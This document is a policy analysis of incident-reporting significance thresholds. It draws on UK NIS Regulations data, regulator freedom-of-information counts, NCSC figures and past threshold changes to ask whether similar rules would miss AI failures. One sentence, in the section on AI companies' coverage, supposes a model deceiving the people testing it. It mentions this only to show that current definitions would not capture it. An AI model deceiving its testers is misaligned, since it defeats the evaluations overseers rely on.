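# Would a significance threshold leave most AI incidents unreported? Evidence from the UK NIS Regulations and the first AI reporting laws

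## What a reporting threshold is and what the UK test says

An incident reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell a public authority about incidents, which are broadly events in which a system caused harm or failed in a way that matters for safety or security. Each law narrows this definition differently. Such duties are common in industries where one company's failure can hurt people outside it, such as aviation, medicine and energy, and lawmakers in California and the European Union have recently written them for AI developers. Most of these laws also set a significance threshold, a level of seriousness below which the organisation does not have to report an incident.

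The UK has had such a threshold for its critical infrastructure since May 2018. The *Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018*, or NIS Regulations, require operators of essential services (organisations in energy, transport, health, water and digital infrastructure) to report an incident to their sector's regulator, called the competent authority, only if it has "a significant impact on the continuity" of the service. Regulators received 30 reports of cybersecurity incidents under the Regulations in 2024. Over a similar period, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a technical agency that grades incidents by severity but has no regulatory role, counted 89 significant incidents. Whether a similar threshold would leave most failures of advanced AI systems unreported depends partly on what the UK rule requires and who must follow it.

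### Why governments require reports, and why they set a cut-off

One purpose of reporting is to warn others. Under the NIS Regulations, the competent authority must pass each report to the national computer security incident response team, which must issue early warnings and alerts about risks and incidents. The NCSC performs this role. If attackers reach one hospital through a software supplier, a warning lets the supplier's other customers check their own systems. After consulting the operator, the authority or the response team may also inform the public if that would help handle the incident or prevent another.

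Regulators also want to learn from incidents. Ofcom (2022), the communications regulator, which oversees digital infrastructure, said in a consultation on its NIS guidance that reports help it understand the causes of disruption and spot trends that no single company could see. Ofcom also uses the reports to judge whether operators are meeting their security duties and whether to open an investigation. The Northern Ireland Department of Finance's *NIS Incident Reporting Guidance* requires a review after each incident closes to establish the cause, whether the operator could have prevented the incident, and whether its security measures were proportionate.

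Enforcement is in tension with the other purposes, because an operator that reports candidly may give the regulator evidence to use against it. The Department of Finance tries to ease this worry by stating that having an incident is not in itself an infringement, but failing to report a qualifying one is.

A duty to report every incident would be unworkable. Under the NIS Regulations an incident is any event that does actual harm to the security of computer networks, devices or the data on them. Read literally, that includes a single infected laptop. Each report takes up the operator's staff time, possibly during a recovery, and the regulator must then read it and follow it up; Ofcom acknowledged both burdens. *Directive (EU) 2016/1148* (2016), the European law that the UK rules put into effect, said that one aim of notification was to "ensure that the most serious incidents are reported".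 A threshold therefore gives up some information about smaller events so that operators and officials can concentrate on the large ones. How worthwhile that is depends on how much they could have learned from the smaller events.

### The four steps from event to report

An incident appears in the authority's count of mandatory reports only if the organisation is under the duty, the event meets the threshold, someone notices it, and the organisation then reports it. If *N* is the number of incidents that matter in a given period and *R* the number of mandatory reports, then

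*R* = *N* × *c* × *t* × *d* × *r*

where

- *c* (coverage) is the share of the *N* incidents that happen at organisations under the duty;
- *t* (threshold) is the share of those that fit the law's definition of an incident and are serious enough to require a report;
- *d* (detection) is the share of those that the organisation notices and recognises for what they are;
- *r* (reporting) is the share of those that it goes on to report.

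Each share applies only to the incidents that passed the previous step. The reporting gap, *N* − *R*, is the number of incidents that matter minus the number reported to the authority under the mandatory duty.

In an invented example, 100 incidents matter, with *c* = 0.6, *t* = 0.25, *d* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.75. Sixty happen at organisations under the duty, 15 of those meet the threshold, staff notice 12, and the authority receives 9 reports. Of the 91 missing incidents, 40 fell outside coverage, 45 fell below the threshold, 3 went unnoticed, and 3 were noticed but not reported. With no threshold (*t* = 1) and the other values unchanged, the authority would receive 36 reports, four times as many, and still miss 64 incidents. Even 36 is probably too high, because small incidents are easier to overlook and to justify not reporting, so *d* and *r* would tend to fall as *t* rose.

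In this example, 85 incidents were not reportable, meaning organisations had no legal duty to report them. Another 6 were reportable but not reported. Neither group appears in the authority's records, so an outsider cannot tell them apart, but they need different remedies. Only a change in the law or its guidance would bring in incidents that are not reportable, while better monitoring, inspections and penalties would bring in reportable incidents that went unreported. Comparing totals, such as 30 against 89, cannot show which of the four shares is low.

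### Regulation 11: the continuity test

Regulation 11 of the NIS Regulations requires operators of essential services to report events that meet two requirements. First, the event must be an incident, meaning that it has an actual adverse effect on the security of the systems. Security means the systems' ability to resist anything that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or of the services that depend on those systems. Second, the incident must have a significant impact on the continuity of the essential service. This second requirement, the continuity test, excludes more events than the first.

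To decide whether an impact is significant, the operator must consider three factors: how many users the disruption affected, how long the incident lasted, and how large an area it covered. These measure the size of an interruption, but not what an intruder read or copied, or how close the operator came to something worse. If an intruder spends three months inside a water company's control network, learns how it works and leaves without touching a valve, the company has suffered an incident because it has lost confidentiality. But since no customer lost water, the company need not report it on the wording alone.

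The cause of an interruption does not affect whether it must be reported. *The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018* (2023), the Department of Health and Social Care's guide for the health sector in England, includes software faults, power cuts and natural disasters as well as attacks, if the effects are large enough.

The operator makes the initial assessment of its own incident, and both Ofcom and the Department of Finance stress that this responsibility stays with the operator whatever figures the regulator publishes. Ofcom advises operators to report when in doubt. The regulator can act on an unreported incident only if it has some reason to suspect one. It can then demand information about events that have harmed, or could have harmed, the operator's systems, and serve an enforcement notice for failure to report. Penalties under the Regulations run up to £17 million.

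The operator must report in writing without undue delay, and within 72 hours of becoming aware that a qualifying incident has occurred. The report must give the incident's time, duration, nature and impact, and any likely cross-border effect, but only so far as the operator can reasonably be expected to know these things. In health, the seriousness of an incident may emerge long afterwards, for instance when doctors assess what happened to patients whose treatment it delayed. The Department of Health and Social Care then counts the 72 hours from when the operator learns of that assessment.

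### Regulation 12: substantial impact on a digital service

Regulation 12 sets a separate duty for online marketplaces, online search engines and cloud computing services. They must report an incident to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, if it has a "substantial impact" on the provision of their service. The deadline is again 72 hours.

This test is wider than the one in regulation 11, despite the similar wording. Besides users, duration and area, the provider must consider how much the incident disrupted the service and how much it affected economic and societal activities. The ICO's *Incident reporting*, the guidance for these providers, counts damage to the authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data as disruption, along with loss of availability. Data theft can therefore qualify even if the service never went down.

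The duty is narrower in another respect. It applies only if the provider has access to information that enables it to assess whether the impact is substantial, and the provider need not collect information that it lacks. A cloud company often cannot see what its customers do with its machines. If it cannot tell how much an incident harmed those customers, the duty may never arise. In the formula, poor visibility therefore lowers *t* as well as *d*, because some incidents that a better-informed provider would have to report are no longer reportable. Regulation 11 has no equivalent exemption, so an operator with limited knowledge must still make a report, though a shorter one.

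### How guidance turns the words into numbers

Neither regulation contains a numerical threshold. Competent authorities set the thresholds for each sector in guidance, and these differ a good deal in what they measure.

| Service | Examples of what triggers a report | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Health, England | Any excess death or casualty; more than 50 patients at risk of clinical harm; closure of a major trauma centre's emergency department for over 3 hours; cancellation of 1,500 outpatient appointments or 250 inpatient episodes | Department of Health and Social Care |
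| Marketplaces, search engines and cloud services, UK | More than 750,000 user-hours of unavailability; loss of integrity, authenticity or confidentiality for more than 15,000 UK users; a risk to public safety, public security or life; damage of over £850,000 to one user | ICO |
| Electricity generation, Northern Ireland | Unauthorised access to a control system; loss or potential loss of more than 350 megawatts | Department of Finance |
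| Drinking water, Northern Ireland | Loss of supply, immediate or expected within a day, to more than 4,000 properties for more than 6 hours | Department of Finance |
| Rail, Northern Ireland | Cancellation of 30% of an operator's services within 24 hours | Department of Finance |
| Internet address look-up (DNS resolvers), UK, as of November 2022 | Loss or serious degradation of half of capacity for 30 minutes | Ofcom |

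The English health figures date from the guide's September 2023 update and go well beyond the three statutory factors. The Department of Health and Social Care makes a single excess death enough, even though one death would score close to nothing on users, duration and area. The guide limits this to deaths that occur immediately and as a direct result of the incident. A patient who dies a year after a missed scan would be hard to count under this limit, although the missed scan might have put the patient among the 50 at risk.

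A digital service provider must report an incident that meets any one of the four thresholds. A user-hour is one UK user without the service for an hour, so 750,000 user-hours could mean 750,000 people for one hour or 31,250 people for a full day. A service with ten million UK users would pass that threshold after four and a half minutes of a total outage, and one with 30,000 users only after 25 hours. A provider with fewer than 15,000 users could lose all their data without meeting the 15,000-user threshold, and would have to report only if the incident met one of the others. (Data protection law may separately require a report if the data are personal.) The law firms DAC Beachcroft and Bristows, in *New incident reporting thresholds for digital service providers*, both list the 15,000 figure among the thresholds that replaced the EU's after Brexit. According to Bristows, the change took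 effect on 12 January 2022 and moved the figures from legislation to ICO guidance. The ICO can now revise them itself, though it has promised to consult first.

The thresholds also differ in legal force. Ofcom describes its own as proxies. An operator must report any incident with a significant impact, even if it falls below them, though Ofcom would start from them when investigating a failure to report. The Department of Finance likewise warns that an incident outside its list may still be significant. The ICO, however, tells digital providers to notify it only if an incident meets one of its four thresholds. A cloud company can therefore more or less assume that it need not report an incident below the thresholds, but an operator of essential services cannot.

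Several of these triggers concern danger more than damage and do not require any interruption. They include unauthorised access to a power station's control system, a potential loss of 350 megawatts and a risk to life. Regulators have in effect widened the test through guidance. It is less clear how far the wider test would hold if an operator contested it, because operators need only "have regard to" guidance, and the duty in regulation 11 still depends on an impact on continuity.

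### Near misses and below-threshold reports

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The NIS Regulations have no such category. They define an incident as an event that has an actual adverse effect on security, and a "risk" as any reasonably identifiable event that could have one. An attack that a firewall blocks is at most a risk, and nobody has to report it. An intrusion that staff catch before it disturbs the service is an incident because it compromised security, but it fails the continuity test, so nobody has to report it either. Both could be near misses, and there might be more to learn from the intrusion.

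An organisation can still volunteer a below-threshold report, which tells a regulator about an incident that did not meet the legal threshold. The ICO encourages such reports, and the Department of Finance invites operators to report "near miss" or "likely to be significant" incidents on the same form as mandatory ones. Some organisations may be responding. In answer to a freedom-of-information request, the ICO (2024) counted 19 reports since 2020 of events that it did not consider NIS incidents, alongside 17 others. It did not break down why the 19 failed to qualify, so they may include misunderstandings. Ofcom had asked its operators to report incidents with the potential to exceed a threshold, but concluded in 2022 that the voluntary approach had "proved ineffective", after learning of several outages from the press and companies' websites.

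### Who must report, and whether an AI company would

The Regulations also set thresholds for which companies they cover. A company becomes an operator of essential services if it provides a type of service that the Regulations list and exceeds the size set for that type. For a DNS resolver, the size is 500,000 different UK internet addresses served in a week. In English health care, the Regulations cover NHS trusts, the integrated care boards that plan and fund local services, and certain independent providers. A competent authority may also designate a company below the size threshold if an incident there would be likely to cause significant disruption, but the company must still provide a listed type of service, and supplying an AI model is not one.

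A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, could come under regulation 12 only if its product counted as one of the three digital services. The most likely candidate is cloud computing, which the Regulations define as a service that "enables access to a scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources". Customers who send requests to a model over the internet draw on a shared pool of processors that expands with demand, but they receive only the output of one program and cannot use the processors for anything else. A search engine, as defined, must in principle search all websites and return links. A chatbot comes close to this if it looks things up on the web and cites the pages, but not if it answers from its training alone. These definitions predate the products, and whether they cover them is open to argument. The AI and Digital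 Regulations Service (2024), an official source of advice for developers of AI and digital tools in health care, only lists the three kinds of service that have duties.

A provider based abroad that offers one of the three services in the UK must nominate a UK representative, which brings it under the duty. According to the ICO's *Key concepts and definitions*, small firms are exempt if they have fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet below €10 million, counted across the whole group if the firm belongs to one. No leading AI company would qualify for this exemption. Some of them also run search engines or cloud platforms, but their reporting duties apply only to those services.

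The authority can more dependably learn of an AI failure from the developer's customer. If a hospital trust relies on an AI tool and the tool's failure closes its emergency department, the trust must report once the closure passes the threshold. The developer need not report unless it is an operator or a digital service provider under the Regulations. The authority would then hear about the failure from the trust, which knows how its patients were affected but may know very little about what happened inside the model.

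Even with coverage, an event must also meet the Regulations' definition of an incident. A model can give dangerous medical advice, or deceive the people testing it, while every server runs normally and all data stay intact. It is hard to say how such an event compromises availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality. For such failures, both *c* and *t* are close to zero under the present rules.

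In October 2026 the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the government would look at how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill's regime. The Bill, which would extend reporting to significant incidents that cause no immediate disruption, was still before Parliament at the end of November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

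## What UK records show about incidents below the threshold

*On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (Ali and Hicks, 2026) gives the first UK-wide count of the cybersecurity incidents that organisations report under the NIS Regulations. Ali and Hicks work at the Alan Turing Institute, a UK research institute for data science and AI, and the NCSC funded their research. News reports would have been a poor substitute for regulators' files because, by one estimate they cite, only about 3% of cyber incidents become public, and those are not typical of the rest.

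The competent authorities send a yearly report on NIS incidents to GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, but GCHQ is exempt from the UK's freedom-of-information laws. Ali and Hicks therefore sent 22 requests to the authorities themselves, starting in late September 2025, and had the last answers by 20 November. They had to persuade some authorities to answer, including Northern Ireland's Department of Finance, which at first refused to give even totals. The Drinking Water Inspectorate and the Department for Transport gave totals but withheld the types of attack, with the Inspectorate citing national security.

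### What the competent authorities received in 2024

The answers add up to 103 NIS reports for 2024, 30 of which (29%) concerned cybersecurity. Many of the rest were presumably failures that involved no attacker, such as the power cut that led to one of the six English health reports.

| Sector | Reports in the count | Of these, on cybersecurity | Further reports outside the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
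| Health, Scotland | 34 | 7 | No figure |
| All sectors, Northern Ireland | 33 | 8 | No figure |
| Transport, England and Wales | 11 | 3 | No figure |
| Drinking water, England and Wales | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Health, England | 6 | 5 | 48 |
| Digital service providers (ICO) | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Digital infrastructure (Ofcom) | 4 | 2 | None, but 3 of the 4 were voluntary |
| Civil aviation | 1 | 0 | No figure |
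| Energy, Great Britain | 0 | 0 | No figure |
| Drinking water, Scotland | 0 | 0 | No figure |
| Total | 103 | 30 | 59 |

Scotland's health boards and Northern Ireland account for 67 of the 103 reports, although only about one in nine people in the UK live in those two countries. England has roughly ten times Scotland's population, but the count includes only 6 reports from its health service and 34 from Scotland's. Regulation 11 applies in both countries, and Scottish hospitals are unlikely to fail that much more often, so officials probably sort incidents differently. The Department of Health and Social Care received 54 reports and put 48 of them below the threshold. The Scottish Government gave a single total, which included a report of an infected plug-in on a corporate website. The plug-in had added links to adult content and a program that mined cryptocurrency, which seems unlikely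 to have had a significant impact on the continuity of health care.

Even the Scottish total is uncertain. In answer to an earlier request, the Scottish Government had said that it received 20 NIS reports in 2024 across all sectors, fewer than it later gave for health alone. Eleven of the 20 arrived more than 72 hours after the incident occurred, but they may still have met the deadline, which runs from when the operator becomes aware of the incident.

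Ofcom received only one mandatory report about digital infrastructure during the year, but it classed two of its four reports as cybersecurity incidents, both attempts to overwhelm a service with traffic. At least one of those two, which are counted in the 30, must therefore have been voluntary.

### Thirty reports against 89 incidents

In its reporting year from September 2023 to August 2024, the NCSC handled 430 incidents and graded 89 of them "significant" or "highly significant". It has since called such incidents nationally significant. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that this means they caused sustained disruption to essential services or affected national security. A spy who copies government secrets, for example, may affect national security without disrupting any services.

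Since 30 is about a third of 89, Ali and Hicks suggested that the NIS Regulations may miss around two-thirds of the incidents in these grades. They acknowledged that the NCSC and the competent authorities classify incidents differently, that the NCSC deals with organisations outside the Regulations, and that it has sources besides mandatory reports. Their inference needs testing on each of these points, and on what the two totals count.

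The two periods overlap by only eight months. In the following reporting year, to August 2025, the NCSC counted 204 nationally significant incidents, so its figure for the calendar year 2024 would probably be higher than 89. If incidents fell evenly within each reporting year, the figure would be

(8/12 × 89) + (4/12 × 204) ≈ 127.

The NIS total counts reports, and one attack can produce several because each operator reports what happened to its own service. Five of Scotland's seven cybersecurity reports came from a single data breach at a supplier called SMS-Teknik. Counting that breach once reduces the total from 30 to 26. Northern Ireland's Department of Finance counted eight cybersecurity incidents but added that none was a direct attack on the reporting organisation. Some of the eight may have begun with an attack on a supplier, in which case they belong in the comparison, but the department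 did not say. Leaving out all eight gives a minimum of 18.

| NIS cybersecurity reports, 2024 | Number | As a share of 89 | As a share of 127 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Ali and Hicks counted them | 30 | 34% | 24% |
| With the supplier's breach counted once | 26 | 29% | 20% |
| Also without Northern Ireland's eight | 18 | 20% | 14% |

These corrections all widen the gap, and removing Ofcom's voluntary reports would widen it slightly more. Even 34% may be too high, because nobody has matched the NIS reports to the NCSC's incidents one by one. Some of the 30 reported incidents, such as the infected website, were probably too minor for the NCSC's upper grades, so fewer than 30 of the 89 incidents in those grades may have produced a NIS report.

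The 89 include incidents at organisations that the Regulations do not cover. Removing these would be the largest correction, and the one that could narrow the gap, but nobody outside government can make it. Slaughter and May cite an estimate that a ransomware attack on the retailer Marks & Spencer cost over £300 million, but the Regulations do not cover retail, so an attack on a shop cannot enter the operators' count however much damage it does. Banks are also outside the Regulations because they already had equivalent rules.

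If half of the 89 incidents, about 45, affected organisations under the duty, the 18 to 30 reports would amount to between 40% and 67% of them. If only 30 did, operators could in principle have reported every one. Dividing 30 by 89 gives a rough value for *c* × *t* × *d* × *r* in the formula from the previous section, not for *t* alone. The comparison shows that the mandatory duty gives the government a partial view of serious cyber incidents in the UK, but it does not show how many of the missing incidents the significance threshold excluded.

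A Scottish comparison avoids some of these problems, though the numbers are very small. The Scottish Cyber Coordination Centre's *Scottish Cyber Activity Report 2026* reports that the centre helped handle 183 incidents across the Scottish public sector between 2018 and early 2026, or about 23 a year. These include minor incidents and cover councils, schools, central government, health bodies and suppliers. Scotland's health boards reported seven cybersecurity incidents in 2024, or three if the supplier's breach counts once. Three against a yearly average of about 23 is not obviously low for one part of the public sector.

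### Which kinds of attack reach the regulator

The types of incident are more informative about the continuity test than the totals are. All five cybersecurity incidents that met the threshold in English health care involved ransomware, which attackers use to lock an organisation's files and demand payment. Ransomware stops people working, so it affects continuity almost by design. According to Ali and Hicks, however, ransomware made up only 10% of the significant and highly significant incidents charted in the NCSC's review of the year to August 2025.

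The UK authorities disclosed something about the nature of 16 of their 30 cybersecurity reports, and they identified none of those 16 as espionage. Espionage was more prominent in the advisories that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published in 2024, some of them with allied agencies. Ali and Hicks found that 14 of these advisories described real attacks, of which five concerned espionage and five concerned ransomware.

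This is to be expected from a test that measures interruption, since a spy usually wants the service to keep running. The evidence is limited because agencies choose which attacks to write about in advisories, five ransomware cases are a small sample, and the authorities disclosed nothing about the attacks in the other 14 reports. Operators may also fail to detect espionage, which changing the threshold would not fix.

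The reports also lack some of the information about causes that a regulator most needs to warn other hospitals. The Department of Health and Social Care told Ali and Hicks that it held no data on how the attackers first got in, even for the five ransomware attacks.

### The NCSC's counts since 2024

Nationally significant incidents rose from 89 to 204 in a year, while the total the NCSC handled barely changed, from 430 to 429. Their share of the total therefore rose from 21% to 48%. Attacks may have become more serious, or the NCSC may have concentrated its help on serious cases or graded them more severely. Ali and Hicks take the rise as a sign that under-reporting is greater than two-thirds. That follows only if many of the additional incidents hit organisations with a duty to report and NIS reports did not rise to match, but their NIS figures stop at the end of 2024.

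A more recent count is closer to the sectors the Regulations cover. The NCSC managed over 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and the organisations that support it in the 12 months to May 2026, according to Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure*. About three-quarters had links to hostile states. The count excludes retailers but includes suppliers that the Regulations may not cover, and it does not separate serious incidents from lesser ones. If the NCSC is right about who was responsible, many of these attackers probably wanted information or access they could use later more than a ransom, and the continuity test tends to miss such intrusions.

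Launching the NCSC's 2026 review in November, its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of "an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents" in the coming months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). He said this was because AI lets attackers find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a much larger scale. Officials had seen a surge in the weaknesses software companies were discovering, but experts had not yet observed a matching rise in attacks that use them.

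### Reports that regulators received although the duty did not apply

Below-threshold reports are better evidence about the threshold, because someone noticed each incident and told a regulator. Failure to detect the incident or unwillingness to report it therefore cannot explain why it is missing from the mandatory count. Four of the authorities gave Ali and Hicks figures that separate mandatory reports from the others. Ali and Hicks did not publish the percentages or the combined total below, which are calculated from those figures.

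| Authority | All reports, 2024 | Within the duty | Share within the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Health and Social Care | 54 | 6 | 11% |
| Drinking Water Inspectorate | 14 | 9 | 64% |
| ICO | 11 | 5 | 45% |
| Ofcom | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| Total | 83 | 21 | 25% |

About one report in four fell within the duty, but 54 of the 83 reports came from health. In the other three sectors together, about half did (15 of 29). The ICO's figure for 2024 is similar to its longer record, since its published totals for the period since 2020 show 17 NIS incidents among 36 reports. The threshold therefore seems to exclude between a third and nearly nine-tenths of what organisations choose to report, depending on the sector and how its regulator defines the threshold.

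Water is the only sector whose figures also separate cybersecurity incidents below the threshold from those above it. Water companies reported eight cybersecurity incidents, three of which met the threshold, and six incidents of other kinds, all of which met it. This fits the idea that a continuity test catches burst systems and power failures more readily than intrusions. But companies may not bother to volunteer reports of small technical faults, which would produce the same pattern.

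Some of the 62 reports may have fallen outside the duty for reasons other than significance. The ICO said only that it did not consider its six to be NIS incidents. The Regulations may not have covered the organisations involved, or the events may not have harmed the security of any system. The Department of Health and Social Care referred to incidents that "met the thresholds", so the threshold is the more likely reason for its 48. It also said that its 54 reports were a mixture of cybersecurity incidents and broader resilience problems, but did not say how many of the 48 were of each kind.

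The 83 reports almost certainly under-represent incidents below the threshold, because reporting those is voluntary. So fewer than a quarter of all the incidents that operators noticed probably met the threshold. The share could be higher among incidents that matter, because many of the below-threshold reports may have concerned trivial events. Outsiders cannot check this, since the reports' details are not always disclosed. The Drinking Water Inspectorate, for instance, would not describe its five reports.

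These 62 incidents count towards the reporting gap because no one had a duty to report them, but regulators learned about all of them and could act on them. In English health care, officials heard about eight incidents below the threshold for every one above it. Ofcom, which had already found voluntary reporting ineffective, received only three reports of incidents below the threshold in digital infrastructure in 2024. Voluntary reporting can evidently fill much of the gap in one sector and very little in another. Part of the reason may be that hospitals are mostly public bodies that answer to the same department that collects the reports.

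### Why the government thought it was missing incidents

Reports were already scarce before 2024. The UK Government's *Second Post Implementation Review of the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018* (2022) counted 13 NIS incidents in 2019 and 12 in 2020, not all of them necessarily cyber-related. Other figures in the review imply that there were about 440 operators of essential services at the time, so on average an operator would have reported an incident about once every 36 years.

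Few people in the field would believe that serious incidents are so rare. The department cited a Bridewell Consulting survey in which 86% of critical infrastructure organisations had detected an attack in the past year and 93% of those had suffered at least one that succeeded, or four in five of all the organisations surveyed. But a successful attack could be as minor as one employee giving away a password, and Bridewell sells security services, so the survey is evidence that incidents were common but not that serious ones were.

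The department's stronger evidence, from the NCSC, was a "stark contrast" between the number of incidents that organisations in the NIS sectors told the NCSC about informally and the very low number that operators officially reported to their regulators. Both counts come from the same sectors, which avoids much of the coverage problem that weakens the comparison of 30 with 89. However, the informal reports still include some from organisations too small for the duty to apply. The department withheld the NCSC's numbers as too sensitive to publish, so readers cannot check the size of the contrast.

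It blamed overly high thresholds in regulators' guidance and a narrow definition in the Regulations, which left out incidents that damaged an operator's systems without interrupting the service. When such incidents went unreported, regulators had no chance to help the victim before a follow-up attack or to warn organisations that the attackers had not yet reached. Regulators can revise their own guidance, but changing the definition requires legislation.

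The review also contains evidence that the threshold was not the whole problem:

- **Coverage.** Over half of the digital service providers in the department's survey (54%) had not found it easy to tell whether the Regulations applied to them. A company that does not know it has a duty will not report.
- **Capacity.** Among operators of essential services, 42% felt that they lacked the skills and capacity to meet their obligations, which include recognising a reportable incident.
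- **Fear of penalties.** The department saw signs that organisations held back reports in case they led to a fine, although no regulator had yet issued one under the Regulations.

The survey behind the first two findings had only 82 responses, a response rate of 14%, and only 13 digital service providers answered the question about coverage. The fear of penalties may have had some basis. Stuart Davey of the law firm Pinsent Masons said at the time that the firm was advising on a case in which an operator of essential services had been threatened with a fine.

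The survey was more encouraging about voluntary reporting. Some 45% of the operators who answered said that the Regulations had made them more likely to tell their competent authority about an incident below the threshold, and 42% said the same about telling the NCSC. Only a minority of operators answered, and they were stating intentions, but the 48 below-threshold reports in English health care two years later suggest that some organisations acted on those intentions.

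Reports have since risen from 12 in 2020 to 103 in 2024, even though regulation 11 still applies the same continuity test. Part of the increase may come from differences in which authorities each count includes. Without Scottish health and Northern Ireland, the 2024 total would be 36, still three times the 2020 figure, so the number of reports evidently depends on more than the wording of the law. Between those years, several regulators issued new guidance, and operators had more time to get used to the duty.

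### The generator that stopped for four days

In July 2026 a cyberattack forced a small British power generator offline for four days, according to The Telegraph and the Financial Times, which linked the attackers to Iran. The energy minister, Michael Shanks, would not discuss who was responsible or where it happened. He wrote that "nobody lost power" and called the generator "tiny" (Reuters, *UK briefs energy chiefs after Iran cyber attack targets small power generator*, in The Jerusalem Post). The Telegraph described it as probably the first time hackers had shut down a power plant in Britain.

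An unnamed government source told the paper that the site was far too small for mandatory reporting to apply. But ComplexDiscovery's *Four days offline, and a threshold already under review* explains that two separate tests decide whether an operator must report.

Whether a company is under the duty depends on its size. In Great Britain, the Regulations cover electricity companies with at least 2 gigawatts of generating capacity, counted across all affiliated companies, and those that supply more than 250,000 customers. The capacity rule also leaves out generators that do not connect to the high-voltage transmission network. Whether a tiny plant is covered could therefore depend on whether it belongs to a large group. The government has not named the operator, so outsiders cannot tell whether this one is covered.

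If the operator is under the duty, the next step is the continuity test. The outage lasted four days, which counts towards significance, but no users lost their supply and the area affected was probably negligible, so the operator could reasonably have concluded that it need not report. Northern Ireland's guidance might have led to a different answer, because it lists unauthorised access to a power station's control system as a trigger for reporting, whether or not any customer notices. But that guidance applies only to generators of 350 megawatts or more, so it would not cover a tiny standalone plant.

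The energy department told Ali and Hicks that it had received no NIS incident reports from the whole sector in Great Britain in 2024. That could mean few incidents occurred, but the department would have given the same answer if attackers had shut down several small generators, or had broken into large ones without cutting anyone's power.

The government found out about the July attack. Several accounts say that someone reported it to the NCSC, but they do not establish who. Ministers briefed the heads of energy companies on 24 August, two days after The Telegraph's story and several weeks after the attack. Officials may have warned companies privately before then. If no reporting duty applied, the Regulations did not require the operator to provide the information needed for such a warning, or to provide it by any deadline.

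The energy department and the regulator Ofgem had asked the industry about the size limits before the story broke. Of 49 respondents, 19 wanted to change the limit for electricity generation, more than for any other limit, while seven thought the existing limits were broadly right and warned against burdening small companies that pose little risk to the system. Lowering the limit would bring more small generators under the duty, but under the present continuity test, an operator could still lose four days of production to an attack without having to report it, provided that the rest of the grid maintained the electricity supply.

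## What happened when other thresholds were lowered or raised

If a regulator lowers its threshold and keeps counting reports from the same companies, the increase shows roughly how many incidents the old threshold excluded. This is better evidence than comparing 30 reports with 89 incidents, because the same body counts both totals. But the method works only if coverage, detection and willingness to report stay about the same, and something besides the threshold usually changes. UK regulators have lowered NIS thresholds at least twice, for digital service providers in January 2022 and for internet infrastructure after a consultation that ended a year later. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would replace the continuity test itself.

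### Ofcom's lower limits for internet infrastructure

In November 2022 Ofcom proposed the first real change to its thresholds since May 2018. Under most of the existing thresholds, a company had to report if it lost half of its service for 30 minutes or an hour, depending on the type of service. The proposal would reduce this to a quarter of the service for 15 minutes. For internet exchange points, where separate networks connect to each other, the threshold would fall from a 90% loss of capacity to 50%.

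Ofcom gave the example of a registry, a company that keeps the directory of internet addresses that share an ending, such as .uk. The smallest registry that the Regulations cover answers 14 billion queries a week, so losing a quarter of its capacity for 15 minutes would leave about 5.2 million queries unanswered.

Ofcom acted because of outages between 2020 and 2022 that fell below the old thresholds and that companies had mostly not reported. It listed six, and the last column of the table below shows the result of applying the proposed thresholds to Ofcom's figures.

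| Company | Date | Share of service lost | Duration | Above the proposed threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | July 2020 | 50% | 27 minutes | Yes |
| LINX, a London internet exchange | August 2020 | 100% | 17 hours 19 minutes | Yes, on these figures |
| 123 Reg | November 2020 | No figure | 6 days | Depends on the share lost |
| LINX | March 2021 | No figure | 13 minutes | No |
| LINX | March 2021 | No figure | 16 minutes | Depends on the share lost |
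| Namesco | December 2021 | 10% | 30 minutes | No |

Ofcom wrote that companies should report such incidents in future, but at least two of the six would still fall below its new thresholds. One was two minutes too short, and the other affected too small a share of the service. The 17-hour LINX outage is puzzling, because a total loss of that length should have passed the old threshold too. The 100% figure may describe a single site, in which case the new threshold might not cover that outage either.

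It is also hard to say how much these outages mattered. Ofcom estimated that the Namesco outage affected up to 61.7 million people. It counted everyone in the UK with internet access, since any of them might have tried to visit one of the websites or email someone there. The number who did so in that half hour must have been far smaller.

Ofcom expected its proposed lower thresholds to increase reports by around 50%, based on past incidents that would have met them. It then lowered the thresholds, according to *Ofcom lowers thresholds for reporting Network and Information Systems incidents*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin. Ofcom received one mandatory report in 2024.

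That result is weak evidence about whether the estimate was right, because the starting number was so small. All the NIS regulators together received only 22 reports in 2021, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's impact assessment, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). Suppose Ofcom would have received an average of one report a year under the old thresholds and 1.5 under the new ones. If reports arrive independently of each other, it would still get one or none in about 56% of years. A single report in 2024 is therefore consistent with both Ofcom's forecast and no effect at all.

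The result is still evidence against there being many outages just below the old limits, or at least many that companies would report once the guidance told them to. If the change had brought in ten reports a year, a count of one would be very unlikely. Companies also volunteered three reports in 2024, so even under the lower limits, more reports were voluntary than required.

### UK-sized thresholds for digital service providers

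In January 2022 the UK replaced the thresholds for online marketplaces, search engines and cloud services, which came from an EU regulation, with lower ones set by the ICO. Some of the EU thresholds depended on how many people across the EU an incident affected. After Brexit the government judged these "generally too high to trigger reporting in the United Kingdom", as Pinsent Masons' *UK incident reporting laws updated as ransomware attacks rise* records. It worried that the ICO might never hear about serious disruption to UK users. Providers now had to consider the area affected within the UK.

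Reports to the ICO stayed rare, at around four a year since 2020 and five in 2024. The reporting duty covers more than 500 digital service providers, so fewer than one in a hundred made a mandatory report in 2024. Nobody can measure the effect of the change without separate figures for 2020 and 2021, but it clearly did not cause a large increase in reports.

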